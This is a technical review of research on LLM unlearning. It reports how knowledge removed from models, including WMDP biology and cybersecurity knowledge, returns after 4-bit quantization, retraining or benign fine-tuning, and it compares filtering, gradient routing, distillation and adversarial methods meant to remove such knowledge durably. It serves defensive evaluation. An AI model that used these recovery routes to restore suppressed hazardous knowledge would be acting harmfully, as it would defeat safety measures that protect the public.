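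A low learning rate doesn't fully explain the recovery either. The fine-tuning that taught the model the novels used the same learning rate as the unlearning, 0.00001, and the same number of passes through its data. Yet the model from before unlearning still scored 85.3 after 4-bit rounding. Rounding preserved most of the small changes that stored the text but erased most of those that hid it.

One possible reason is that rounding moves each weight by up to half a step, which in the example is 0.01, or ten times the unlearning change. If unlearning stops as soon as the text disappears from the output, keeping the text hidden may depend on a delicate balance among many weights, which errors of that size could upset. The stored text itself may tolerate larger errors.

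### What recovery proves

Plain rounding uses only the model's weights, so it cannot add information about the forget set. If a rounded model can reproduce a passage, and a comparable model that was never trained on that passage cannot, the unlearned weights must still have contained the information. Recovery after rounding is therefore clearer evidence of suppression than recovery after retraining, where the new data might supply part of the answer.

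Knowledge can remain in the weights even when rounding fails to restore the answer. In the five-weight toy network, the smallest change that stops it from answering gives weights of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.2. Rounding these to whole numbers restores the original 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the network answers again. If the developer instead lowers the last weight to −2, all five weights are already whole numbers. Rounding then changes nothing, and the network still doesn't answer, even though the first four weights still hold the fact.

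Rounding can also damage knowledge that was still accessible. Lee and colleagues rounded 150 unlearned models to 4 bits, and many then scored lower on measures such as overlap with the correct text. A low score after rounding may therefore reflect general damage to the model.

### Larger and more concentrated changes

If small weight changes are the problem, larger ones are an obvious remedy. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold, to 0.0001, and updates only the parts of the model that respond most strongly to the forget set. Adding SURE to NPO with retain training kept the overlap score for the novels at 0 after 4-bit rounding, compared with 66.0 without it.

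However, SURE also lowered the rounded model's score on retain-set questions from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient ascent and retain training, it reduced the score on a general trivia test from 6.7 to 0. Using the higher learning rate on the whole model did more damage, and three of the four methods then scored below 2 on retain-set questions.

Another way to make larger changes is to train an adapter and merge it into the model before rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* did this with learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0007. With gradient ascent and fixed predictions, the model scored 0 on both text overlap and questions about the novels. Rounding to 4 bits raised the overlap score to only 0.14 and left the question score at 0.

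But the same paper's ordinary unlearned models hardly recovered either. It tested four methods with a retain loss on both the novels and the news articles. Rounding to 4 bits did not increase text overlap in any of these eight cases, and it improved the answers to forget-set questions in only one, by a single point. Some of the models had barely unlearned anything, so there was little to restore, but others had forgotten a great deal. Gradient ascent with fixed predictions had reduced text overlap on the novels to 0, and it stayed there after rounding, whereas Zhang's group saw it reach 75.6. Recovery through rounding evidently depends on details of the training, and these results give little reason to think the adapters prevented it. The adapters also did poorly on the news articles. With them, gradient ascent with retain training left a text overlap of 40 after 4-bit rounding, compared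 with 46 for the original model after rounding.

### Training with rounding in mind

QUAIL tries to prepare a model for rounding during unlearning. For each possible next token $k$, it compares the original model's score $z_k$ with the unlearned model's score $z'_k$, and adds the penalty

$$\max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2} - |z'_k - z_k|\right)$$

The penalty disappears once the two scores differ by at least half a point. Mishra and Mehreen argue that such a difference requires weight changes large enough to survive rounding, but many smaller changes can add up to the same difference. If 10,000 weights each increase by 0.0001, and each has an input of 1, the output rises by one point.

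The results don't support the method either, although the paper presents it as a success. Without the penalty, text overlap on the news articles rose from 0 to 24.4 after 4-bit rounding. The lowest score after rounding in any setting that used the penalty was 24.2. In the setting that Mishra and Mehreen call the best, the rounded model scored 35.0, almost as high as the original model's 36.2 after rounding.

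*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports better results for another method. In a model that had unlearned the news articles this way, 4-bit rounding raised text overlap from 1.1 to 5.8 and the question score from 19.4 to 28.8. Even after rounding, both scores were below those Zhang's group measured in a rounded model that had never seen the articles.

The method in *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model so that its internal activity on forget-set text points in a different direction from the original model's. It updates only one weight matrix in each of four layers and removes the parts of each update that would most affect the retain set. The table compares KUDA with the other methods on the novels. The studies used different set-ups, so small differences between rows mean little.

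| Method | Text overlap, before and after 4-bit rounding | Retain-set questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, Zhang and colleagues | 99.8, then 85.3 | 66.9, then 50.5 |
| SURE with NPO and retain training | 0.0, then 0.0 | 46.1, then 43.2 |
| Adapter with gradient ascent and fixed predictions | 0.0, then 0.1 | 62.2, then 50.3 |
| KUDA | 0.1, then 1.6 | 62.0, then 48.0 |

For the novels, Fang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, the same rate at which the ordinary methods failed in Zhang's tests. So unlearning can survive rounding without a higher learning rate, and the kind of change to the weights probably matters as well as its size.

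### Rounding and hazardous knowledge

Fang and colleagues also tested KUDA on WMDP, where random guessing would score 25%. Before unlearning, the three models scored 60–74% on biology and 42–45% on cybersecurity.

| Model after KUDA | Biology, before and after 4-bit rounding | Cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 29.9%, then 29.3% | 26.8%, then 26.4% | 57.1%, then 54.8% |
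| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2%, then 25.5% | 25.1%, then 25.0% | 60.6%, then 52.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.4%, then 26.7% | 26.2%, then 25.0% | 68.9%, then 65.1% |

No hazardous-knowledge score rose at 4 bits, and the 8-bit scores stayed within a point of the unrounded ones. But rounding lowered the Llama model's general-knowledge score by nearly 8 points, and the same damage could have masked some recovery in biology. Fang and colleagues also didn't test rounded versions of the original models, or of models unlearned with competing methods, on WMDP, so their results can't show whether KUDA is unusually robust or whether WMDP scores tend to stay low after rounding whatever the method.

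*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result for a different method. The unlearned model's average WMDP score rose only from 24.4% to 25.4% after 8-bit rounding, but 8-bit rounding rarely restores much knowledge. The paper also describes the loss of unlearning at 4 bits as small.

A developer who plans to release only a rounded model could round first and unlearn afterwards. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* reached 26.3% on a model already in 4-bit form. But this order does not suit every method. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), RMU lowered the WMDP score to 28% on an 8-bit model but only to 45% on a 4-bit one.

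The tests of SURE, the adapters and QUAIL did not cover hazardous knowledge. Fang and colleagues point out that the WMDP material is spread widely through the training text, so there is also no model that never had the knowledge. They tried other attacks on KUDA, including prompts that emphasise key words in a question, but did not try retraining the model.

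## How much unlearned knowledge returns after retraining?

Most unlearned knowledge returns after retraining if the model learned it in its original training and still works normally after unlearning. Researchers have found this with general knowledge and with the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. But retraining can also teach a model things it never knew, and few tests have included a model without the knowledge for comparison, so it is less certain how much knowledge returns than that some does.

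### What retraining adds

Researchers also look for hidden knowledge by using unusual prompts and editing a model's internal activity, but retraining gives them the most freedom because it can change any weight. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that retraining on a small part of the forget set, or on related data, often quickly restores much of the knowledge.

Recovery alone is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. Suppose a model has unlearned the birth years of 100 people and a tester retrains it on those same birth years. The model will answer correctly afterwards, but so would a model whose earlier training data never mentioned these people.

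A better test retrains the model on some facts and asks about others that nobody could infer from them. The model could still get some answers right by using patterns in how the questions were written. If the right option tended to be the longest, for example, a model could learn this from the training questions and use it on the rest. Retraining a model that never had the facts shows how much such patterns raise the score.

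In the invented example below, a tester retrains three models on 100 four-choice questions and then tests them on 100 others. One set of questions contains almost no clues, and the other contains many.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining, few clues | After retraining, many clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Unlearned | 26% | 60% | 60% |
| Never had the facts | 25% | 30% | 56% |

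Without the bottom row, the two sets of questions give the same result. The unlearned model reaches 60/72, or 83%, of the original's score. With the bottom row, the tester can estimate the share of the knowledge that was still in the weights:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{unlearned} - \text{never had the facts}}{\text{original} - \text{never had the facts}}$$

All three scores were measured after retraining. The share is 71% (30/42) for questions with few clues and 25% (4/16) for questions with many. On the questions with many clues, nearly all of the unlearned model's improvement came from the retraining.

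### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test of this kind around a strict definition of removal. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the true answer and $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning, the information is gone when

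$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used retraining to estimate it.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and four collections of facts. The first paired twentieth-century events with their years. The second used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and grouped its subjects so that the groups had little in common. The third was a reduced version of WMDP. Many of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity overlapped or tested a skill instead of a fact, and an aggressive filter left 785. The fourth consisted of random birth years for invented people, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning.

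For each collection, the researchers made the model unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrained it on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. They used plain sentences for unlearning and four-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that a method could not succeed just by making the model avoid one format. The three methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

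On the three collections that the model knew from its original training, every method failed. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as well on the facts left out of retraining as the original model did after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing earns 25%, but correcting for that doesn't change the conclusion. If the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing would reach 36% of its score by guessing. A model that reached 88% of its score would get about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original model's score.

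Stronger unlearning didn't help much either. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical events until the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but its accuracy on the unlearned events was still high after retraining. So the need to protect other knowledge can't be the only reason unlearning is shallow.

The invented birthdays provide the paper's cleanest evidence of hidden knowledge because they are the only collection with a true control, a model that had never seen them. After retraining, the control's best result across many settings was 31.2%, so the 6 points above guessing could be chance. After RMU, retraining brought back most of the original accuracy. Since retraining taught the control almost nothing about the birthdays left out of it, the RMU model must still have had them in its weights.

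The other two methods did much better on the birthdays, with recovery rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, the control would have a similar recovery rate, so these methods may have erased the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than original training does, which would make them easier to remove. Their results for hazardous knowledge should therefore carry more weight than those for birthdays.

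The birthday result also shows how sensitive such tests are to small flaws in the data. In an early version, a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining brought the information back. When the researchers removed the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two unlearning methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

To check that their test could detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger deliberately hid some in a model. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays until it scored 98%. Then they unlearned the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the first half unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. They point out that the test could still miss facts that are hidden separately, each in a different place, so a failure to recover knowledge does not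 prove erasure.

### Retraining on the forgotten material itself

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, asked when unlearning can be reversed and whether it damages the model's other abilities. In most experiments, they retrained models on the entire forget set and then tested them on it. This is the hardest case for a developer, but it mixes knowledge the model recovers with knowledge it learns anew from the retraining. In some runs, a model that originally scored 78.9% on the forget set reached 83.8% after unlearning and retraining. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have improved the model's internal representations, but extra training on the test material is a simpler explanation.

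Their comparison of different retraining texts is more informative. They trained a model with 6 billion weights for 100 rounds of gradient ascent on academic abstracts and program code, which reduced its accuracy on the forget set to zero. Then they retrained it on text from the forget set, the retain set or unrelated sources. The table shows its accuracy on the forget set after retraining.

| Amount of text, compared with the forget set | Forget-set text | Retain-set text | Unrelated text |
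|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The last column may overstate how much knowledge of the abstracts stayed hidden in the model. Unrelated text can't have taught the model what particular abstracts said, but it may have restored the general ability to predict text. This much gradient ascent wrecks a model's general abilities; in a run with slightly smaller steps, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. A model that can predict text in general can predict much of an abstract it has never seen, and testing a model trained without the forget set would have shown how much.

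Larger unlearning steps made the loss permanent, but only by destroying the model. When Xu and colleagues used steps ten times the size of their smallest, retraining on the forget set brought accuracy to just 2.1% on that set and 1.8% on the retain set. With the smallest steps, both returned to about their original levels. Before retraining, the model's internal activity had already shifted more than ten times as far in the runs that retraining could not reverse as in those it could. Qwen3-14B, the largest model they tested, also recovered after small steps but not after large ones.

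Xu and colleagues found one possible exception, a method that changes only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. It reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 51.4%, a substantial loss but not a collapse. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified because they retrained these models only on retain-set or unrelated text. In the table, even a little forget-set text worked far better than a moderate amount of either.

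### Recovery after harmless fine-tuning

People fine-tune downloaded models for ordinary purposes, so it matters whether they could restore hazardous knowledge by accident. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tests this with "benign relearning", which means retraining on data that gives no direct information about the test questions. It looks at questions that the original model answered well and the unlearned model answered badly.

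Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a result from a group led by Jakub Łucki. Unlearning with RMU had lowered a model's WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%, and retraining on a handful of examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. The test has just under 1,300 questions, so the retrained model answered about 400 more correctly, far more answers than a handful of examples could contain.

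Not all harmless text has this effect. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), retraining on a small amount of forget-set text, or of text relevant to it, fully restored the WMDP scores of models unlearned with methods related to RMU, but irrelevant text did not. This is compatible with the Łucki group's result if their retain set contained ordinary biology, which is harmless but close to what the model had unlearned.

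The same paper found that retraining on one of the two hazardous subjects also restored the other. Text about computer security doesn't contain answers to biology questions, so the retraining probably reversed an effect that unlearning had on both subjects at once. Stone and Jupp's linear networks recovered unrehearsed items in a similar way.

Developers can't easily predict which fine-tuning will be safe. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that the subject of the new text matters, but Yoon and colleagues found that similar sentence structure could matter more than a similar subject. A developer who checked only the topics of the new training data could miss the risk.

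### Hazardous-knowledge tests in 2026

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, used a range of methods to make Llama 3.1 8B unlearn the WMDP material, then gave 11 of the resulting models the same limited retraining. The table groups the models by how unlearning had affected them and gives the change in their average score on biology and cybersecurity.

| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Points regained |
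|---|---|---|
| Almost no change to the model | Three recent methods | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Lower WMDP scores, general ability mostly intact | RMU, a variant of RMU, NPO and two related methods | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| General collapse | Gradient ascent, gradient difference and one other | 0.0 to 1.2 |

After retraining, the RMU model and its variant recovered practically all the points they had lost to unlearning. RMU regained 27.4 points and its variant 30.2. Gradient ascent had reduced the model's score by 55.1%, to about the level of guessing, which implies that the original scored about 56%. From that baseline, RMU's 48.4% reduction was a loss of about 27 points, and its variant's 53.9% reduction was a loss of about 30.

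The three models that unlearning barely changed serve as a partial control. Their scores hardly moved after the same retraining, so this retraining does not raise WMDP scores in general. It could still have taught the RMU models things that these three already knew.

The collapsed models regained almost no unlearned knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that these models had already lost their general abilities, so the low recovery is not evidence of careful erasure. A ranking based only on how little knowledge returns would put these useless models near the top.

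In the test by Xiao and colleagues, the model unlearned with their best method can also stand in for one that never had the knowledge. After the same retraining, its biology score stayed close to guessing, while their RMU model's score rose to about 50%. If the retraining had supplied the answers, the first model should have learned them too, unless unlearning had also made it a slower learner. Most of the RMU model's recovery therefore probably came from knowledge left in its weights.

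These experiments provide little evidence about very large models. Ataee and Triantafillou also applied RMU to Qwen3-32B, but it left that model almost unchanged, so there was little for retraining to reverse. Their retraining tests used an 8-billion-weight model, and Xu and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion.

### Facts, answering ability and general competence

A multiple-choice score may rise after retraining because the model has regained the ability to answer questions, without relearning the facts. RMU scrambles a model's internal activity, which may make it hard for the model to choose any option sensibly, and retraining could fix that. But this ability alone would only bring the score to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. To reach 50% or 60%, the model needs either information about the answers or clues in the questions.

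Feng and colleagues found evidence of such clues when they fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about invented authors from a popular unlearning benchmark. Phi-1.5 came out before the benchmark, so its original training couldn't have covered these authors, yet its accuracy on questions left out of the fine-tuning improved significantly. Such clues could also explain part of the recovery in tests without a control.

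The way a test scores the answers also matters. Feng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned WMDP biology and scored them in two ways. One method compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. The other gave the model no list of options and compared the average log-probability per token of each answer's text:

$$\frac{1}{|a|} \log \Pr(a \mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ is an answer and $|a|$ is its length in tokens. Judged by the letters, the models returned to about their original accuracy. Judged by the text, they did not, and the gap was especially clear after NPO.

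Choosing the right letter still takes information, so the second result doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. The difference may be like that between recognising a word in a list and recalling it unprompted. Recognition is enough to show that the weights still contain a fact, but not to judge what someone could get out of the model, because a person seeking dangerous help won't have four options to offer.

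The WMDP questions are also only a substitute for dangerous knowledge, and some are harmless even as a substitute. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people rated 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. A model that originally scored 58%, and then lost only the dangerous knowledge, should therefore still score about

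$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 30\%$$

Harmless questions could explain a recovery to 30%, but not one to 55%.

A larger problem is that WMDP tests facts, not the skill to use them. Deeb and Roger's design cannot easily test that skill, because it needs pieces of knowledge that are independent of each other. They give programming as an example of an ability that is hard to divide into such pieces.

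A network could also relearn quickly because of its general competence. In Zhou's experiment, earlier learning saved only about 18% of the training steps, so most of the speed came from ordinary learning.

Testing facts that the retraining left out avoids this problem when the facts are arbitrary, because a model can't work out an invented person's birthday from general competence. It works less well for WMDP, since a model that is good at biology can work out some answers from knowledge that unlearning was meant to preserve. The recovery of one subject after retraining on the other is harder to explain this way, because text about cybersecurity doesn't teach biology, however fast the model learns. General competence could explain it only if unlearning had also suppressed the model's ordinary biology knowledge and the retraining had revived it.

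## Can hazardous knowledge be removed for good?

Developers can come close to removing hazardous knowledge for good. The best evidence is for methods that control what a model learns during its original training, or that copy its behaviour into new weights. Methods that adjust a finished model have improved, but researchers have tested them less severely.

Researchers have turned to filtering the training text partly because safety fine-tuning is fragile, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

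### Leaving the knowledge out

A model that was never trained on text about a subject has no hidden trace of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to the WMDP biology questions. The strict version of their filter drops every document that contains at least two terms from a list of technical words, about 8% of the documents. A milder version, used only in the last stage of training, passes these documents to a small classifier and drops only those classified as hazardous. Running the word search and the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

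A model can score 46% on WMDP biology by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test that doesn't show the options. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and showed no noticeable loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected by fine-tuning could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that turns a model's internal activity on harmful text away from its original direction.

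A filtered model has little knowledge to recover, so the amount of retraining it needs mostly measures how long the subject takes to learn. The result also comes from fairly weak models. The unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, so there was not much knowledge to keep out.

Filtering also removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to help, and they acknowledge that the missing text may affect models in ways that standard tests don't detect. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering by 2025, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

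Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Removing toxic text from the training data does not consistently make models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training text, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without depending on any particular document.

### Removing words instead of documents

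A document filter can miss short passages on a subject in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models had at most 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

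A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model could read these tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. The largest model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both fractions shrank as model size increased.

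Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions, but it harmed biology knowledge less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. The model trained with blanks could still learn to refuse medical questions, and after the same refusal training it refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model.

Rathi and Radford then trained each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. A model that had unlearned medicine with RMU needed the least text, although it started with a much higher error than the filtered models. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, and the model trained with blanks needed 13 times as much. The RMU model most likely needed less text because its weights still held medical knowledge.

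The factor of 1.5 is much smaller than the advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and their subject was narrower than medicine. A document filter that leaves many medical sentences in the training text gives the model a head start.

### Copying behaviour into new weights

Filtering can't help a model that has already learned the material, unless the developer retrains it from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to remove the material with less compute. They first showed that training a model to behave as if it had never learned something is not enough to remove the knowledge. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's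 predictions on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. This is nearly perfect unlearning by the definition in Ren and colleagues' survey, which compares outputs.

Yet when the researchers trained the models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division.

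The two-weight network that outputs $a \cdot b \cdot x$ suggests why. Unlearning had set $a$ to 0 but left $b$ at 1 as a remnant. Training changes $b$ in proportion to $a$, so while $a$ is 0, further copying leaves $b$ at 1. A network with new weights starts with a small random $b$, and copying the outputs would not push it up to 1.

Lee, Foote and colleagues found that distillation into new weights also works when the model being copied has only been through ordinary unlearning. The copy learns the unlearned model's behavior but little of what that model could easily relearn. It also learns any unwanted ability the model still shows. In the arithmetic test, the model unlearned with RMU still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for another method, and its copy resisted relearning less well than the other method's copy.

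Starting from entirely new weights is expensive, so they also tried a compromise called UNDO. It mixes the unlearned weights with random ones, then repairs the damage by distillation. Each weight becomes

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random starting weight, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weight to give up, and $\beta$ scales the noise. If we ignore the noise, $\alpha = 0.6$ would reduce $b$ in the two-weight network from 1 to 0.4. The first relearning step would then move the output 16 times as far as in a network that never had the fact, instead of 100 times. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it would be 4 times.

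Larger values of $\alpha$ also slowed relearning in the real models, but made the repair take longer. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. Developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, and unlearning first would then add little computation.

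The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. On WMDP, Lee, Foote and colleagues used an existing model with 2 billion weights and set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\beta$ to 0. This shrinks every weight to three-quarters of its size, so the old trace is fainter but still present when the repair begins. The method slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but general knowledge fell by about 4.9%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this result to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used. That is plausible, but we still don't know how well the full method would work on hazardous knowledge in a large model.

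### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

If a network stored a subject in a few known weights, a developer could delete those weights and leave the rest alone. Ordinary training spreads knowledge too widely for this. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) changed the training so that chosen text updates only chosen parts of the network.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues directed what a model learned from the word "California" into a single number in its internal activity. After training, that number was also linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not directed what the model learned from those words. They call this "absorption". Once part of a network becomes useful for a subject, the model also uses it for related text, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the subject. This could give the method an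 advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete, because a filter has no effect on hazardous text it misses.

Their tests of removal were weak, though. They trained a small model on children's stories, then deleted the part that had learned about forests and trees. When all the stories were labeled, and after adjusting for general damage to the model, it resisted retraining on 64 stories only about as well as a model treated with RMU, another unlearning method. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, they directed what it learned from 20 virology-related words to a chosen part of the network, and later retrained the model on just two documents.

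Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a version called selective gradient masking. In each layer of a model with 254 million weights, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They then trained it on Wikipedia, treating each article in one of three ways:

| Article | Reserved weights | Other weights |
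|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Learn | Take part but do not change |
| Labelled as not biology | Switched off | Learn |
| Unlabelled | Learn | Learn |

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The model then needed retraining on 92 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model. A strictly filtered model needed the same amount, but a model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 13 million. So deleting the weights does seem to have removed the localised knowledge.

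They measured absorption in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. When they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, the model kept only about as much Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of that amount. This leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The trend is promising, but all of these models are far smaller than current ones.

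Selective gradient masking needs about 5–6% more computing to reach the same general performance. The masked model might relearn hazardous knowledge more slowly partly because it is weaker overall, so Shilov and colleagues compared it with models trained on filtered data, stopping their training early to match its general performance. In the later stages of retraining, the masked model behaved like one trained on weakly filtered data, but it still resisted relearning far better than a model treated with RMU.

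*Memorization Sinks* (2025) casts more doubt on whether knowledge can be confined. It used a similar technique to isolate texts that a model had memorised through repetition. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers deleted anything, and worse still afterwards. The paper concludes that a network needs some units that learn from all the text. Shilov's method may avoid part of this problem because most of its training text is unlabelled and updates every weight. It also isolates a whole subject, which may be easier than isolating particular passages.

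### Practising against an attacker

Some unlearning methods simulate the retraining they are meant to resist. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, make a copy of the model and train it on the forget set, as an attacker would. They then work out which weight changes would make the copy forget, and apply those changes to the main model.

In the two-weight network, this could change the remnant that ordinary training leaves intact. Retraining would raise the copy's $a$ above 0, and unlearning could then lower $b$. Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that something similar happens in language models. In their view, ordinary unlearning makes the parts that store the knowledge dormant, and training can't change those parts until the copy reactivates them.

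MUDMAN also skips any change that would harm performance on the retain set. If unlearning would lower a weight but training on the retain set would raise it, the weight stays unchanged. This rule accounted for most of the improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also simulates an attack. Overall, MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR on models with up to a billion weights. The researchers rejected any WMDP run that lost more than one percentage point of general knowledge.

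That is a small loss of useful knowledge, but TAR is fairly easy to beat. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency. Sondej and colleagues also left out TAR's first stage to make the methods comparable. They chose MUDMAN's settings by running hundreds of trials against one fixed kind of retraining, so a different kind might restore the knowledge more easily.

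It is also unclear how much of the old trace MUDMAN removes. The method worked best when it changed the first layer of each feed-forward block. Sondej and colleagues think this is because those weights can switch a unit off, and ordinary training can't change the weights into or out of a unit that stays off. If they are right, part of the protection comes from making the knowledge harder to recover through retraining, and some of it may still be in the network. They say retraining on some facts and testing the model on others, as Deeb and Roger did, could settle the question, but they did not run that test.

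Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, target a model's internal activity more directly. They train a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless text using that activity, while training the model to make the two indistinguishable. This produced deep changes in the units that encode toxicity, and the models resisted retraining better than those treated with other methods. But the retraining used only 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, far less data than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien's test. The method also removes a behaviour rather than a body of facts, so the result doesn't directly apply to hazardous knowledge.

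### How far the weights move, and which ones

If shallow unlearning fails because it barely changes the weights, moving them further might help. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue that models resist relearning better when unlearning moves their weights further from their values before unlearning. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, object that random damage also moves weights far. They argue that unlearning should change the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.

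Their reason is that a weight whose input is zero on some text does not change when the model trains on that text. If unlearning alters weights whose inputs are active only on the forget set, later training on harmless text can't undo the change. An attacker who has some of the forget set can still change those weights by training on it, so the argument is weaker against such an attacker.

Across 30 unlearned models, a score based on this idea predicted resistance to relearning much better than distance did. The rank correlation with the amount regained was −0.78 for the score and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The score separates broad kinds of method well but is poor at ranking methods that change nearly all the weights a little.

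Chen and colleagues also turned the idea into a method, forget-retain pruning, which alters the trace itself by setting the chosen weights to zero. The table shows results for a model with 14 billion weights that unlearned the WMDP cybersecurity material, before and after retraining on retain-set text. Selective pruning is an older method that removes whole units.

| Method | Distance moved | Cybersecurity, before and after retraining | General knowledge (MMLU), before retraining |
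|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0 | 58.3%, then 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 26 | 47.9%, then 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective pruning | 464 | 51.5%, then 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Forget-retain pruning | 443 | 42.9%, then 41.7% | 66.8% |

Neither pruned model regained anything, but forget-retain pruning lowered the general knowledge score by 12 points and left the cybersecurity score well above the 25% expected from guessing. After correcting for guessing, the share of cybersecurity questions the model could answer fell from about 44% to about 24%, so the method removed less than half of that knowledge.

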